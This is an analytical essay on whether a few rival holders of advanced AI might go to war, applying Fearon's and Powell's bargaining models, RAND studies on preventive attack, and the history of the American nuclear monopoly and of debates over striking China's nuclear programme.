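# The risk of destructive war among a few rival holders of advanced AI

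## Why rivals fight when both would gain from a deal

Advanced AI could leave control over the future with a few factions. A faction here is a state, company, group or person that controls advanced AI and can act on its own against the others. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how this could happen. Large undertakings today need many human workers (the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak), and somebody has to convince them that the work is at least acceptable. A faction with enough AI workers could do without this persuasion. The first developer to automate AI research might also pull far ahead, because each generation of systems would help to build the next, possibly up to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. If its rivals lag far enough behind,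 the leader may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. If they lag by only a few months and automate AI research too, several factions may end up with power at once. None of this is certain, and 80,000 Hours also gives reasons why power might stay spread out. For instance, the feedback in AI research could die out, letting slower developers catch up.

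A world with several rulers may have advantages over a world with one. *The value of moral diversity*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that rulers who want different things can strike deals that benefit each of them, and that a ruler who has to argue with equals may reflect better on his values than a dictator surrounded by yes-men. The plurality benefit is the resulting gain in expected future value, where future value means how good the whole long-run future is compared with the best achievable. But the paper also lists a higher likelihood of conflict as a drawback of diversity. *Decisive strategic advantage*, on the EA Forum, points out that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it. Several factions might therefore each be able to wreck the world while none of them could rule it. Political scientists have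 a well-developed theory that addresses whether such factions would fight, though they built it for states.

### The deals that beat war

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) asks why wars recur even though they are costly. Whoever wins, both sides would have done better to agree on the same outcome beforehand and keep what the fighting destroyed. An explanation of war therefore has to show what stopped the two rulers from finding a settlement they both preferred to fighting, not just that a ruler expected to gain from the war.

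In his model, two sides, A and B, divide a good of size 1, such as disputed territory. A gets a share x and B gets the rest, 1 − x. If they fight, A wins the whole good with probability p and B wins it with probability 1 − p, but fighting reduces A's payoff by cA and B's by cB. Suppose for now that both are risk-neutral, so that each values a gamble at its average payoff. War is then worth p − cA to A, so A prefers any peaceful share larger than that. War is worth 1 − p − cB to B, so B prefers peace as long as x is smaller than p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer any split with x between p − cA and p + cB to war. This interval is the bargaining range, and its width is cA + cB, the two sides' combined loss from fighting.

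The balance of power, p, determines where the range lies but not how wide it is, so a lopsided balance is not in itself a reason for war; the weaker side just gets a worse deal. Fearon measures the costs of war relative to what is at stake, so the same physical destruction gives a smaller cA, and a narrower range, when the prize is larger. This ought to worry anyone thinking about factions that compete for control of the long-run future, where the prize is enormous.

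In his example, two people can share $100 if they agree on how to split it, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning it all. Fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so neither will accept less than that, but any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31 leaves both better off than fighting.

If both sides are certain they will win, each values war at $80. Together they want at least $160, but there is only $100 to divide, so no split satisfies both. Less extreme optimism can also rule out a deal. If each side puts its own chance of winning at 70 percent, each values war at $50, and only an even split is acceptable to both. If both put their chances above 70 percent, no split works.

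### Private information

Fearon explains such optimism by differences in information. Following the game theorist John Harsanyi, he holds that two fully rational parties with the same information would agree on each side's odds of winning. If they disagree, at least one of them knows something the other does not, such as how good its weapons are or what an ally will do. (He accepts that leaders might also disagree because they reason badly about a complicated world, but he counts that as a failure of rationality.) The two could still avoid war by pooling what they know, agreeing on the odds and dividing the good accordingly. But each side also wants a good deal, so it has reason to hide or misstate some of what it knows about its own strength or resolve, and this knowledge is what "private information" means here.

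A side has trouble proving its strength just by announcing it, because a weak side gains as much as a strong one from claiming to be strong. Fearon proves a version of this. If B can announce its willingness to fight without penalty, A makes the same demand whatever B announces (leaving aside cases in which A picks its demand at random), and the risk of war is the same as it would be without any announcement. Acts such as mobilising troops do carry information, because a side that doesn't want to fight will hesitate to take them, but they do so by creating a real risk of war.

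His example of a disagreement about strength is Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were nearly sure they would win. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once, and Japan had far better intelligence about Russian forces than Russia had about Japanese ones. The Japanese government was willing to compromise, and it might have reached a deal if the Russians had known what it knew. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of the Japanese army, and explaining the plan of attack would have ruined it.

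War can also happen when both sides agree on the odds but one is unsure how much fighting would cost the other. Suppose A and B are again dividing $100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and A can make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. War would cost A $20. It would cost B either $20, in which case B will accept $30, or $5, in which case B will hold out for $45. A can guarantee peace by demanding $55. But if A thinks there is a three-in-four chance that B's cost is $20, demanding $70 gives A $60 on average, including the one-in-four chance of war. A therefore does better by risking war, even though neither side wants one and neither has made a mistake.

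Whether peace can be guaranteed depends on what the sides are unsure about. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal literature, explain that if the sides are unsure only about each other's costs and agree on the odds, there is a peaceful deal that every kind of opponent would accept: divide the good in proportion to strength. In the example, this is an even split, which B would accept whether its cost is $20 or $5, and an impartial mediator could propose it. If the sides are unsure about each other's strength, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. A strong side will accept only a large share, so a weak side would claim to be strong unless the claim carried some risk of war. This second case seems more relevant to factions with advanced AI. Companies already use some models that they have not released to the public, as 80,000 Hours notes, and a rival can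 only guess how much such a model would add in a fight.

### Commitment problems

The other main explanation for war, the commitment problem, doesn't depend on secrets. A deal better than war exists, but at least one side will have reason to break it and nobody can enforce it. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. The prospect of retaliation in later dealings helps traders keep their agreements, but it doesn't help here because a man who has been shot can't retaliate.

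In the $100 example, suppose whoever attacks by surprise has a 75 percent chance of winning. A surprise attack is then worth $55, so each side needs at least $55 in peacetime to hold back, and together they need $110. Both sides would still do better under some peaceful split than in any particular war. If A were about to strike first, A could expect $55 and B only $5, so both would gain from a $70–$30 split. But B, holding $30, could then get $55 by striking first itself. In general, no stable split exists once the attacker's advantage (the gap between A's chance of winning if it strikes first and its chance if it strikes second) exceeds the two sides' combined costs.

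A preemptive war is one that a side starts because it thinks an attack is near and wants the advantage of striking first. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause war by themselves. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the value of attacking first, yet they had been at peace with the same weapons until then. His more modest claim, which seems right, is that such advantages narrow the range of deals both sides would prefer to war, and so make every other problem harder to solve.

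A preventive war is one begun to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and Fearon thinks this motive has historically been more common than preemption. The rising side wants to avoid being attacked while it is still weak, and it could offer permanently generous terms. But it cannot bind itself to keep them, and both sides can see that once it is strong it will be able to demand more and its rival will have to give way. The declining side fears the peace it will have to accept, even if it has no reason to fear a later attack. German leaders in 1914 saw the growth of Russian military power this way. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but the promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth making. Fearon does not claim that this alone caused the First World War, only that it made Germany much more willing to risk it. Powell's *War as a Commitment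 Problem* (2006) traces both preventive and preemptive war to large, rapid shifts in power.

### Things that cannot be divided

The model assumes that the two sides can divide the disputed good in any proportion. Some goods, such as a throne, seem indivisible, and if no available division falls inside the bargaining range, war could follow even between rational rulers who trust each other and have no secrets. Fearon accepts this as a third logically possible explanation but doubts that it explains much in practice. Most disputes involve several issues, so a side that gives way on one can get something on another. The parties can also use money to make up a difference, take turns, or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did over construction contracts. Nobody in 1870 proposed that the two candidates for the Spanish throne reign in alternate years, but the obstacle was custom and domestic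 politics rather than the nature of the throne.

Powell goes further and removes indivisibility from the list, which by his count leaves two rationalist explanations for war instead of three. Suppose the $100 is a single banknote that no one can change. Fighting over it is still worth $30 to each side, and tossing a coin for it is worth $50, so both sides prefer the coin toss to war. But the loser of the toss has nothing and can still start a war worth $30 to him. If the money could be split evenly, each side would hold $50 and have no reason to fight. Powell therefore treats the banknote case as a commitment problem. He compares it to a lawsuit in which both parties would save money by going to arbitration, provided that the loser has to abide by the result.

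The lottery argument is a good one, and it changes the remedy, since rivals over an indivisible prize would need a way to enforce the lottery's outcome more than a clever way to divide the prize. But it assumes that each side cares only about who ends up with the prize. Baliga and Sjöström observe that pride and ideology can rule out a coin toss. A ruler who thinks it a betrayal to gamble with a holy city would not see the toss as a less destructive substitute for war, and there may be no deal that such a ruler would prefer to fighting. How many rulers think this way is an empirical question that can't be answered with a model.

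### Rulers who gamble, and rulers who do not pay

The result that a bargaining range always exists assumes that there are two sides, each acting as a single rational agent. It also assumes that war is a lottery that settles the dispute, with no stalemate and no second round. Finally, it assumes that neither side is risk-seeking, meaning that each likes a sure half of what is in dispute at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Fearon considers this last assumption mild, since a ruler who consistently preferred the gamble would eventually lose everything. He allows that Hitler may have been an exception.

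Some evidence suggests it is less safe than it looks to assume that rulers do not like gambles. Gottfried and Trager (2016), in *A Preference for War*, asked a large national sample of American adults to read about a dispute between the United States and Russia over a resource-rich part of the Arctic. The study randomly varied how the dispute ended, how much territory each country got and how aggressively the Russian leader talked. Approval of the president fell when he negotiated for more than half the territory. Voters saw a much bigger difference between getting 30 and 50 percent than between getting nothing and 30 percent, so a president who cares about approval and is offered 30 percent may prefer to gamble on war. Aggressive talk from the Russian leader raised approval after a successful war by 18 percentage points. These results only show what voters say about one imagined crisis,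 and the ruler of a future faction may not face voters. Powell's earlier answer also applies in principle, since a ruler who likes gambles should prefer a lottery to a war with the same odds because the lottery avoids the destruction. But somebody would again have to enforce the result.

Treating each side as a single agent leaves out a more serious problem, which is that leaders decide on wars while soldiers and citizens bear much of the harm. Fearon omits this from his model, though he says he thinks it is very important in practice. Jackson and Morelli include it in *Political Bias and War*. They define a leader's political bias as his share of the gains from war divided by his share of the losses. If both leaders have a bias of one, meaning that each leader's share of the gains equals his share of the losses, some payment from one side to the other will always prevent war, provided the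 deal is binding. If the bias is strong enough, no payment will prevent war.

In the $100 example, a leader who pays none of the $20 cost of war values war at $50. The only split two such leaders would both accept is $50 each, so a deal is still possible. If each leader also gains a private benefit from fighting, such as glory worth $10, each wants at least $60, and no split of the $100 can satisfy both. Game Theory 101's teaching page *Bargaining and Leaders* handles this in the same way, by changing the cost term until the range of acceptable deals disappears.

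AI could make this bias worse if it keeps a war's losses from reaching the ruler. Concentrating power is not enough to do this. An autocrat who owns his whole country stands to gain all the spoils of a war but also to lose the whole country, so his bias ratio is one. 80,000 Hours argues that automation would weaken governments' economic reasons to look after their people, who now work and pay taxes. A ruler whose income and army both come from machines might lose little from a war that killed a great many of his subjects.

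### What the fighters lose and what the future loses

The costs cA and cB are the fighters' own losses, each judged by that fighter's values. They can be large when the loss of future value is small, or small when it is large. A war that killed half the population on both sides would be a catastrophe for the fighters, but little future value would be lost if civilisation recovered and went on to much the same long-run future. A ruinous war is one that permanently destroys a large share of future value. It need not be the bloodiest war, and could consist of wasting resources that neither ruler had plans for.

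A war's outcome has to be compared with the future that peace would have brought, which may be far worse than the best possible one. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* reports that William MacAskill now puts the expected value of the future, given survival, at 5 to 10 percent of what it could be. On an estimate like that, a war that left nothing behind would destroy all the value we could have expected, but only a small part of what was possible.

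A loss that falls on neither fighter does not widen the bargaining range. If the $100 example included a bystander who would lose $1,000 from a fight, the range would still run from $30 to $70, and the two people would still fight if both were confident enough of winning. Future generations are in the bystander's position unless the rulers care about them. A ruler who does care will include the ruin of the long-run future in his own cA and accept a worse settlement to avoid it. Forethought thinks another kind of ruler is plausibly more common, one who wants a pleasant human civilisation in the Milky Way and has little interest in the rest of the universe. The loss of distant galaxies would add little to his cA, however much of the future's value lay in them.

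## A strike on a rival close to superintelligence

Among the motives for war that Fearon describes, advanced AI seems most likely to strengthen the fear of a rising rival. Once a rival has superintelligence, others may be unable to hold it to the terms it offered earlier. Powell worked out how quickly power has to shift, and how little damage a war has to do, for the declining side to do better by attacking.

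### What the rising side can promise

In Fearon's example, two people divide $100 once. Powell has them divide a new sum every period, which better suits a contest over lasting power. Suppose A, the rising side, and B, the declining side, have $100 to divide each year, and both value a dollar next year at 95 cents today. All the years together are then worth $2,000 today. The winner of a war would take everything from then on, less the fraction the fighting destroyed, and the loser would get nothing.

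Suppose that A has an even chance of winning a war this year but would be certain to win one next year, and that a war would destroy a fifth of the total whenever it came. B can attack this year and expect to get $800, half of the remaining $1,600. To keep the peace, A has to offer B at least that much.

A can hand over this year's $100 in full. Its promises about later years are worth less, because from next year on A could fight and be sure of $1,600. B knows that A will never accept less than that, so A can credibly promise at most $400 from later years, the part that fighting would destroy. That $400 is worth $380 today, so A's best credible offer is $480. B prefers to fight, which is worth $800 to it. Both would have done better by splitting the money evenly forever, which would be worth $1,000 to each, but a year later A would have had good reason to demand more.

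The general version needs a few symbols. Set each year's good at 1, and let V be the value of all the years together. Let δ be the value today of one unit next year (0.95 in the example). FA and FB are what the two sides could get by fighting now, and FA′ is what A could get by fighting next year. A's best credible offer is 1 + δ(V − FA′), which is the whole of this year's good plus whatever A could not take by force later. B fights if FB is larger than this. Because V = 1 + δV, rearranging gives the condition for war:

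δFA′ − FA > V − (FA + FB)

The left side is how much the amount A could take by force grows in one period. The right side is the surplus that peace saves, which is everything there is to divide minus what the two rivals could get by fighting. In the example, the amount A could take grows by $720 (from $800 to $1,520) while peace saves only $400, so there is a war, even though neither rival has a secret or has made a mistake.

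### How much destruction a rational side would accept

The condition becomes simpler if both sides are so patient that one year's benefit counts for almost nothing compared with all the later years. If A's chance of winning grows by Δ and war destroys a fraction d of the prize, B attacks when Δ(1 − d) exceeds d, which means when d is below Δ/(1 + Δ). That threshold is about 9 percent when Δ is 0.1 and about 33 percent when Δ is 0.5. It reaches 50 percent when Δ is 1, meaning A goes from certain defeat to certain victory. So in this model, rational rivals don't fight if they expect war to destroy most of the prize, however fast power shifts.

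This is some comfort, since an all-out nuclear war would surely destroy most of what either side wanted. But d is an average over everything that might happen. A strike with a 5 percent chance of setting off a war that destroys everything, and that otherwise does no damage, destroys 5 percent on average, so a risk-neutral B facing a Δ of 0.1 would order it. Facing a Δ of 0.5, B would accept almost a one-in-three chance of total ruin. Rational factions in this model might well start a war that had a sizeable chance of becoming ruinous, though not one they knew would be. And because each side counts only the losses it cares about, the expected loss of future value could be much larger than its own d.

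The speed of the shift matters because the rising side can give its rival a larger share until the shift is complete. In the $100 example, B attacks if a war would destroy less than about 31 percent (slightly under 33, because B is not perfectly patient). Suppose instead that A needs ten years to go from an even chance of victory to certain victory. A could give B the whole $100 every year until then, and B would attack only if a war would destroy less than about 9 percent. A rapid feedback loop in AI research would leave A very little time to make such payments.

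Powell's model also assumes that a war next year would destroy as much as a war this year, which fits superintelligence badly. This assumption protects the weaker side, since A can't seize what the fighting would destroy. If the damage in the example were 80 percent, B could expect only $200 from attacking now. A could get no more than $400 from a war next year, so it could credibly promise B far more than $200, and there would be peace. But if superintelligence gave A a decisive strategic advantage, so that next year it could take everything and destroy nothing, A could credibly promise B only this year's $100. B would then do better to attack now, even though the war would destroy 80 percent of what they were fighting over. B would hold back if it could count on even 6 percent of the money from later years, so a believable promise of restraint from A would not have to be generous.

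### Whether superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage

States keep treaties partly because other states can punish a breach, for instance by cutting off trade or military cooperation. By definition, nobody can punish the holder of a decisive strategic advantage. A state might gain one because its economy outgrew the rest of the world, because its AI invented new weapons, or because it could destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival used them. One estimate is that a state alone in developing superintelligence would have a more than 50 percent chance of gaining such an advantage, though this is a personal judgment with no calculation behind it.

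Suppose B has an even chance of winning a war now. If it waits, either A gains a decisive advantage and takes everything, or nothing changes and the two go on sharing equally. A patient B then does better by attacking whenever the chance of the first outcome is higher than the fraction of the prize that war would destroy. If B put that chance at just over 50 percent, it would prefer a war that destroyed half of everything to waiting. (A could raise this threshold by offering B more than an equal share in the case where nothing changes.)

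Several people think the advantage would be smaller, or slower to arrive. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that a state that built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed humans across a broad range of tasks, would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence. It would also have to do so at a lower cost than by other means, which could sometimes prove unworkable. In a chapter of Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers on competition between the United States and China, Fearon points out that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production. He also expects that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report these doubts in *Superintelligence and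 the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and add that spies might copy any lead before it could be used.

These are good reasons to expect a slower shift, and a slower shift leaves fewer wars worth starting. But B acts on what it expects to happen, and it may know little about its rival's AI. Analysts can photograph a data centre by satellite and estimate its capacity, but they can't tell which algorithms are running inside. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that even the people who test AI systems measure their abilities imprecisely. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computers. Private information would then add to the commitment problem.

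### Whether leaders would attack

The most direct study of the question comes from RAND, an American research organisation that works on defence policy. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios in which pressure for preventive action might turn into war. They found that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is relatively more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

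A later version of the RAND paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both findings. Jack Clark's AI research newsletter, Import AI, quotes the variables on which its analysis depends. Two of them, the kind of shift in power a state expects and the costs of different ways of attacking, have close counterparts in Powell's model. A third is whether an attack would work. In the model a war ends the contest for good, but bombing a data centre might delay the rival by only a year, and the attacker would then face the same problem again with an angrier opponent. The fourth is how far the state thinks conflict with the rival is inevitable. Powell assumes that a side which becomes stronger will use its strength to demand more. A government that trusted its rival not to do this would have much less reason to attack.

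The finding about monopolies makes sense in these terms. A state that already has AGI may be fighting from a position of strength. In Powell's model, if its chance of winning would fall from 90 to 50 percent once its rival caught up, it would attack whenever war would destroy less than about 29 percent of the prize, and its AI might limit the damage. It has also seen what the technology can do, whereas a state about to be overtaken has to act on a forecast, against an opponent whose AI may already be improving its defences. So the leader, rather than the laggard, may be the one to strike, although the obvious precedent, the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, ended without an attack.

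"Low in absolute terms" is a judgment drawn from scenarios, and it depends heavily on what leaders believe. According to the RAND study, as quoted in Import AI, an attack is most likely if leaders think AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets there first. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Explaining how powerful AI could become may make an attack more likely, but the alternative is to say little and hope that powerful AI brings stability when it arrives.

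Disbelief in superintelligence may be reducing the risk of war for now. Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which makes them careless about AI escaping human control but also less likely to go to war over it. This disbelief seems weaker in the United States than in China. In 2024, a commission that reports to the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI, and President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign, at least in public, that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, reports that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence.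 But it also expects China to follow American progress closely, because American AI projects probably won't be secure enough to keep out Chinese spies.

A sceptical government could therefore change its mind late and suddenly, when there was hardly any time left to negotiate. Better information might make it more willing to fight. Powell gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, which made one concession after another while it was unsure how much Hitler wanted. It became more willing to fight as it learned that nothing it was willing to give would satisfy him. Similarly, Rendall and colleagues think a state would be especially likely to risk war over AI if it were clear that its rival's systems were rapidly improving themselves.

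Even a government that did believe in superintelligence might not be able to stop a rival from building it. Cyberattacks might fail. Missiles can reach data centres (in March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain), but the two leading countries in AI both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either of them going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they also note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and suggest that a government might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Their second point seems stronger to me than their first.

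 A government does not have to want a nuclear war in order to order a strike; it only has to think one unlikely enough.

The fighting might also start over chip factories in Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose disputed status already raises fears of a war between the United States and China. Chips make their owner stronger, as the Golan Heights did in 1967. Bargaining over such goods is difficult because a side that makes a concession today is weaker in the next round. Fearon showed in a later model that the two sides can still avoid war if each small concession shifts power only a little, but a single concession that causes a large shift can lead to war. In one version of the model, Powell finds that the shift must be at least d/(1 − d) to guarantee a war, where d is the share of the prize that war would destroy. If war would destroy a tenth of the prize,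 the threshold is about 11 percentage points. Control of the chip factories could plausibly shift power that much in a close race.

A state can also reduce the temptation to strike by making second place less dangerous. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States build a more resilient AI industry and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, whoever reaches AGI first. In Powell's terms, this lowers Δ, because a state that expects to survive being overtaken has less to gain from attacking early.

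### Factions inside a country

Powell's condition does not require the two sides to be states, and the fighting could be a coup or a civil war. Powell finds the same mechanism in existing accounts of coups, transitions to democracy and long civil wars. In each case, one group is temporarily strong, its opponent expects to be stronger later, and no court or constitution can bind the opponent to the terms it offers now.

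A government could be in this position with a company on its own territory. If the company were close to superintelligence, its managers might sincerely promise to keep obeying the law, but the government could not rely on that promise once its police and army could no longer enforce it. The government might therefore seize the company while it still could, and the managers, expecting this, might hide their progress or look for allies among the generals. Such a fight could do little damage. In the model, if seizing the company would destroy only 2 percent of what was at stake, a shift in power of just over 2 percentage points would make it worthwhile. Struggles within a country may thus start more easily than a war between nuclear powers, though most of them would also do less damage to the long-run future.

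Rivalry at home can also cause a war abroad. Powell considers a ruling faction that is more likely to stay in power if it fights a foreign war and wins. Suppose it has an even chance of keeping power under a peaceful deal and a 90 percent chance after a victory. Whoever rules must give the other faction a tenth of the country's resources to prevent a revolt. The country has an even chance of winning the war, which would destroy a fifth of the disputed good. The ruling faction will then accept no less than 66 percent of the good, while the foreign state will concede no more than 60 percent, so they fight. If the country were a single agent, it would accept as little as 40 percent.

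The domestic opposition would gladly compensate the rulers for keeping the peace, but it can't commit to sharing power after it takes over. The problem gets worse as the opposition's guaranteed share shrinks, because holding power is then worth more. An automated army might shrink that share considerably, since a ruler who doesn't fear a revolt doesn't need to placate anyone.

### Why such a war could last

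A war that begins because two sides disagree about their strength should end fairly soon, since the fighting shows them who is stronger. But of the 123 civil wars that started between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten, according to figures Powell cites. (Wars between states are shorter. Those fought from 1816 to 1985 lasted about fifteen months on average.) After a few years of fighting, both sides usually have an accurate idea of what the other can do, so private information is a poor explanation for why they continue. A commitment problem can persist however long they fight, because knowing the enemy better does not make its promises enforceable.

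If a state attacked a rival to stop it from building superintelligence, a ceasefire would leave the rival with its researchers, much of its knowledge and perhaps some hidden chips, so it could resume work. The attacker might therefore insist on occupying the country or removing its government, and a nuclear-armed state would resist either by every means it had. A limited strike could thus grow into a ruinous war that the attacker never intended. Reliable inspection of data centres would help, because the attacker could then stop fighting without having to win outright.

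Without it, a truce would oblige both sides to stay on guard indefinitely, and Powell shows that the expense of doing so can cause war even if power is not shifting. If two patient sides together spend 15 percent of their resources on deterring each other, and a war would destroy only 10 percent, at least one of them would rather fight to end the expense. Eisenhower had a similar worry in 1953. He wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union, if it had to continue indefinitely, "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government", and that the United States might have to consider whether its duty to future generations was to start the war at the best moment.

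## The American nuclear monopoly: a shift in power without a war

By the time Eisenhower wrote that letter, the best moment for a preventive war had probably passed. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb from August 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union first tested one, and American leaders knew their monopoly would end. A state in that position seems to have the motive for preventive war that Powell describes, but the United States did not attack. Only some of its reasons would also restrain a faction with a lead in AI.

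### Who wanted a war

Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill both made the case for attacking the Soviet Union while the United States alone had nuclear weapons. According to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper from the US Defense Department's records, they argued that Stalin should face the kind of preventive war that should have been fought to stop Hitler.

*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) traces similar ideas inside the American government. General Orvil Anderson, the main author of the official report on the bombing of Japan, argued in it that an enemy commits an act of war by building a force meant to eventually destroy America, so destroying that force first counts as defence. In a classified memo, Admiral Ralph Ofstie recommended a preventive war fought largely with nuclear weapons. In 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini urged the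 country to revise its idea of aggression so that it could attack before an enemy did. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, sent the board's report to President Truman with the relevant paragraphs in brackets so that he would consider them carefully. In his covering letter, the secretary of defense described a proposed law that would require the president to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack.

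Gentile calls all of this preventive war, but some of it was closer to preemption, since the Bikini board was worried about an enemy preparing to attack.

The loudest public calls for preventive war came after the monopoly had ended. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the country should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Anderson recommended a preventive war in an interview soon afterwards, and the head of the air force removed him from his post. A single test had not given the Soviet Union an arsenal, so people who feared where the shift in power would end could still see a reason to act quickly. In April 1950 the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret review of American strategy, had warned that within four or five years the Soviet Union would be able to launch a devastating surprise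 attack.

### What the bombs could have done

American planners expected any war with the Soviet Union to be total. One of them, George Lincoln, compared it to Armageddon. They also doubted that atomic bombs would win it quickly.

In May 1949 a committee under the air force general Hubert Harmon estimated what the war plan then in force would achieve (Joint Chiefs of Staff, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*). The plan assumed that Soviet aggression had started the war, but the estimates would apply just as well to an American attack. The air force would bomb 70 cities with a population of 28 million, mostly with atomic weapons, in about 30 days. The committee made the generous assumption that every bomb would get through. The bombing could kill as many as 2.7 million people and injure or otherwise harm another 4 million. It would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent,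 but not permanently. The Soviet government would not surrender, and most of its people would become more willing to fight. Soviet armies could still advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe and the Middle East, although fuel shortages would weaken them later.

The American nuclear monopoly was far from a decisive strategic advantage. The United States could have expected a long war in which the Soviet army overran many of the countries the United States wanted to protect. Suppose American leaders thought a Soviet bomb would lower their chance of winning a later war by 20 percentage points. Under Powell's formula for patient sides, attacking would have made sense only if war destroyed less than about 17 percent of what was at stake. A war on the scale the planners had in mind could easily have destroyed more than that.

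### Why the government said no

American leaders also thought they had more time than they did. Scientific and military experts had predicted that the Soviet Union would not have a bomb before 1952 and probably not until later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*. The planners also thought the bomb had changed war less than later strategists believed. Gentile finds that they treated it as a more powerful means of doing what bombers had already done to Germany and Japan. A government that thinks this way will expect a smaller shift in power when its rival gets the bomb too.

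George Kennan, the diplomat who shaped the policy of containing the Soviet Union, thought Stalin was much less reckless than Hitler. If he was right, the United States could live with a stronger Soviet Union. This belief has the same effect as trust, one of the variables in the RAND study.

Many Americans also thought it wrong to start a war. *Historical Trends on Preemption* treats this as probably the most important reason, and Truman wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." The memoirs are imperfect evidence, because Truman wrote them after deterrence had become the accepted way to think about nuclear weapons. Gentile argues that Truman projected this idea onto earlier years, when military planners were mainly thinking about how to win a war.

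The National Security Council considered war in *NSC 68* and rejected it on practical and moral grounds. It thought that American atomic forces could probably strike a powerful blow and "open the road to victory in a long war", but that the blow alone would probably not force the Soviet Union to give in. It also expected many Americans to find a surprise attack repugnant.

The moral and military objections both weighed against attacking the Soviet Union, so it is hard to tell how much the moral one mattered. A faction with superintelligence might be able to disarm its rivals in an afternoon with few deaths, an option Truman never had. The American record can't show whether moral objections alone would stop such an attack.

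### When a state cannot tell whether its rival is arming

Powell assumes in his model that power will shift. In practice, the shift often depends on a decision by the rival, such as whether to build a bomb, and the declining state may not know what the rival has decided. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro modeled this problem in *Known Unknowns* (2014).

Even a large potential shift in power need not lead to war if the side that would lose power can see what its rival is doing. In a simplified example, A, the rising side, can spend $5 on a weapons programme that would later let it take $40 from B. B can strike first, which costs B $10, does $20 of damage to A and ends any programme that exists. If B can see everything A does, A won't start a programme, because B would strike and A would lose $25 for no gain. B then has no reason to strike. B also wouldn't strike if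 the programme would let A take only $8, because striking would cost B more than that.

Now suppose B has only a 50 percent chance of detecting a programme. If B never struck without proof, A would gain on average by building. If A always built, B would always strike, and A would do better not to build. In the only stable outcome, both sides act unpredictably. A builds 40 percent of the time, and B strikes half the time when it has found nothing. In that case there is still a 25 percent chance that A is building, so a $10 strike costs B exactly as much as the risk of losing $40. Half of all B's strikes hit A when it has no programme. If B's chance of detection rose above about 58 percent, A would stop building and B would have no reason to strike.

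Whether B strikes therefore depends on both the size of the shift and the quality of B's information. If the programme would let A take $80, B would be willing to strike on a one-in-eight chance that A was pursuing it. Debs and Monteiro explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 this way. Inspectors found no active nuclear weapons programme there after the invasion.

The American monopoly fits this account fairly well. The Soviet Union could go ahead with its bomb because the United States would have lost too much in a war to stop it, so the threat of one was not believable. The uncertainty was mostly about when the Soviet Union would have the bomb.

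### China and Iraq

The American debate about China went much the same way. In the early 1960s President Kennedy was deeply worried that China would get the bomb and seriously considered using force. Fuhrmann reports in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that the options included attacking Chinese facilities with tactical nuclear weapons and sending in Taiwanese saboteurs. Kennedy also had an envoy sound out the Soviet leadership about China's programme, but he did not get the cooperation he wanted. A State Department study then argued that a small Chinese arsenal would do little to change the balance of power and that a strike would only delay China's programme. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that a Chinese nuclear test was preferable to an unprovoked American attack, and China tested a bomb the next month. In the terms of the example, they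 thought a strike would be worse than the shift in power it prevented.

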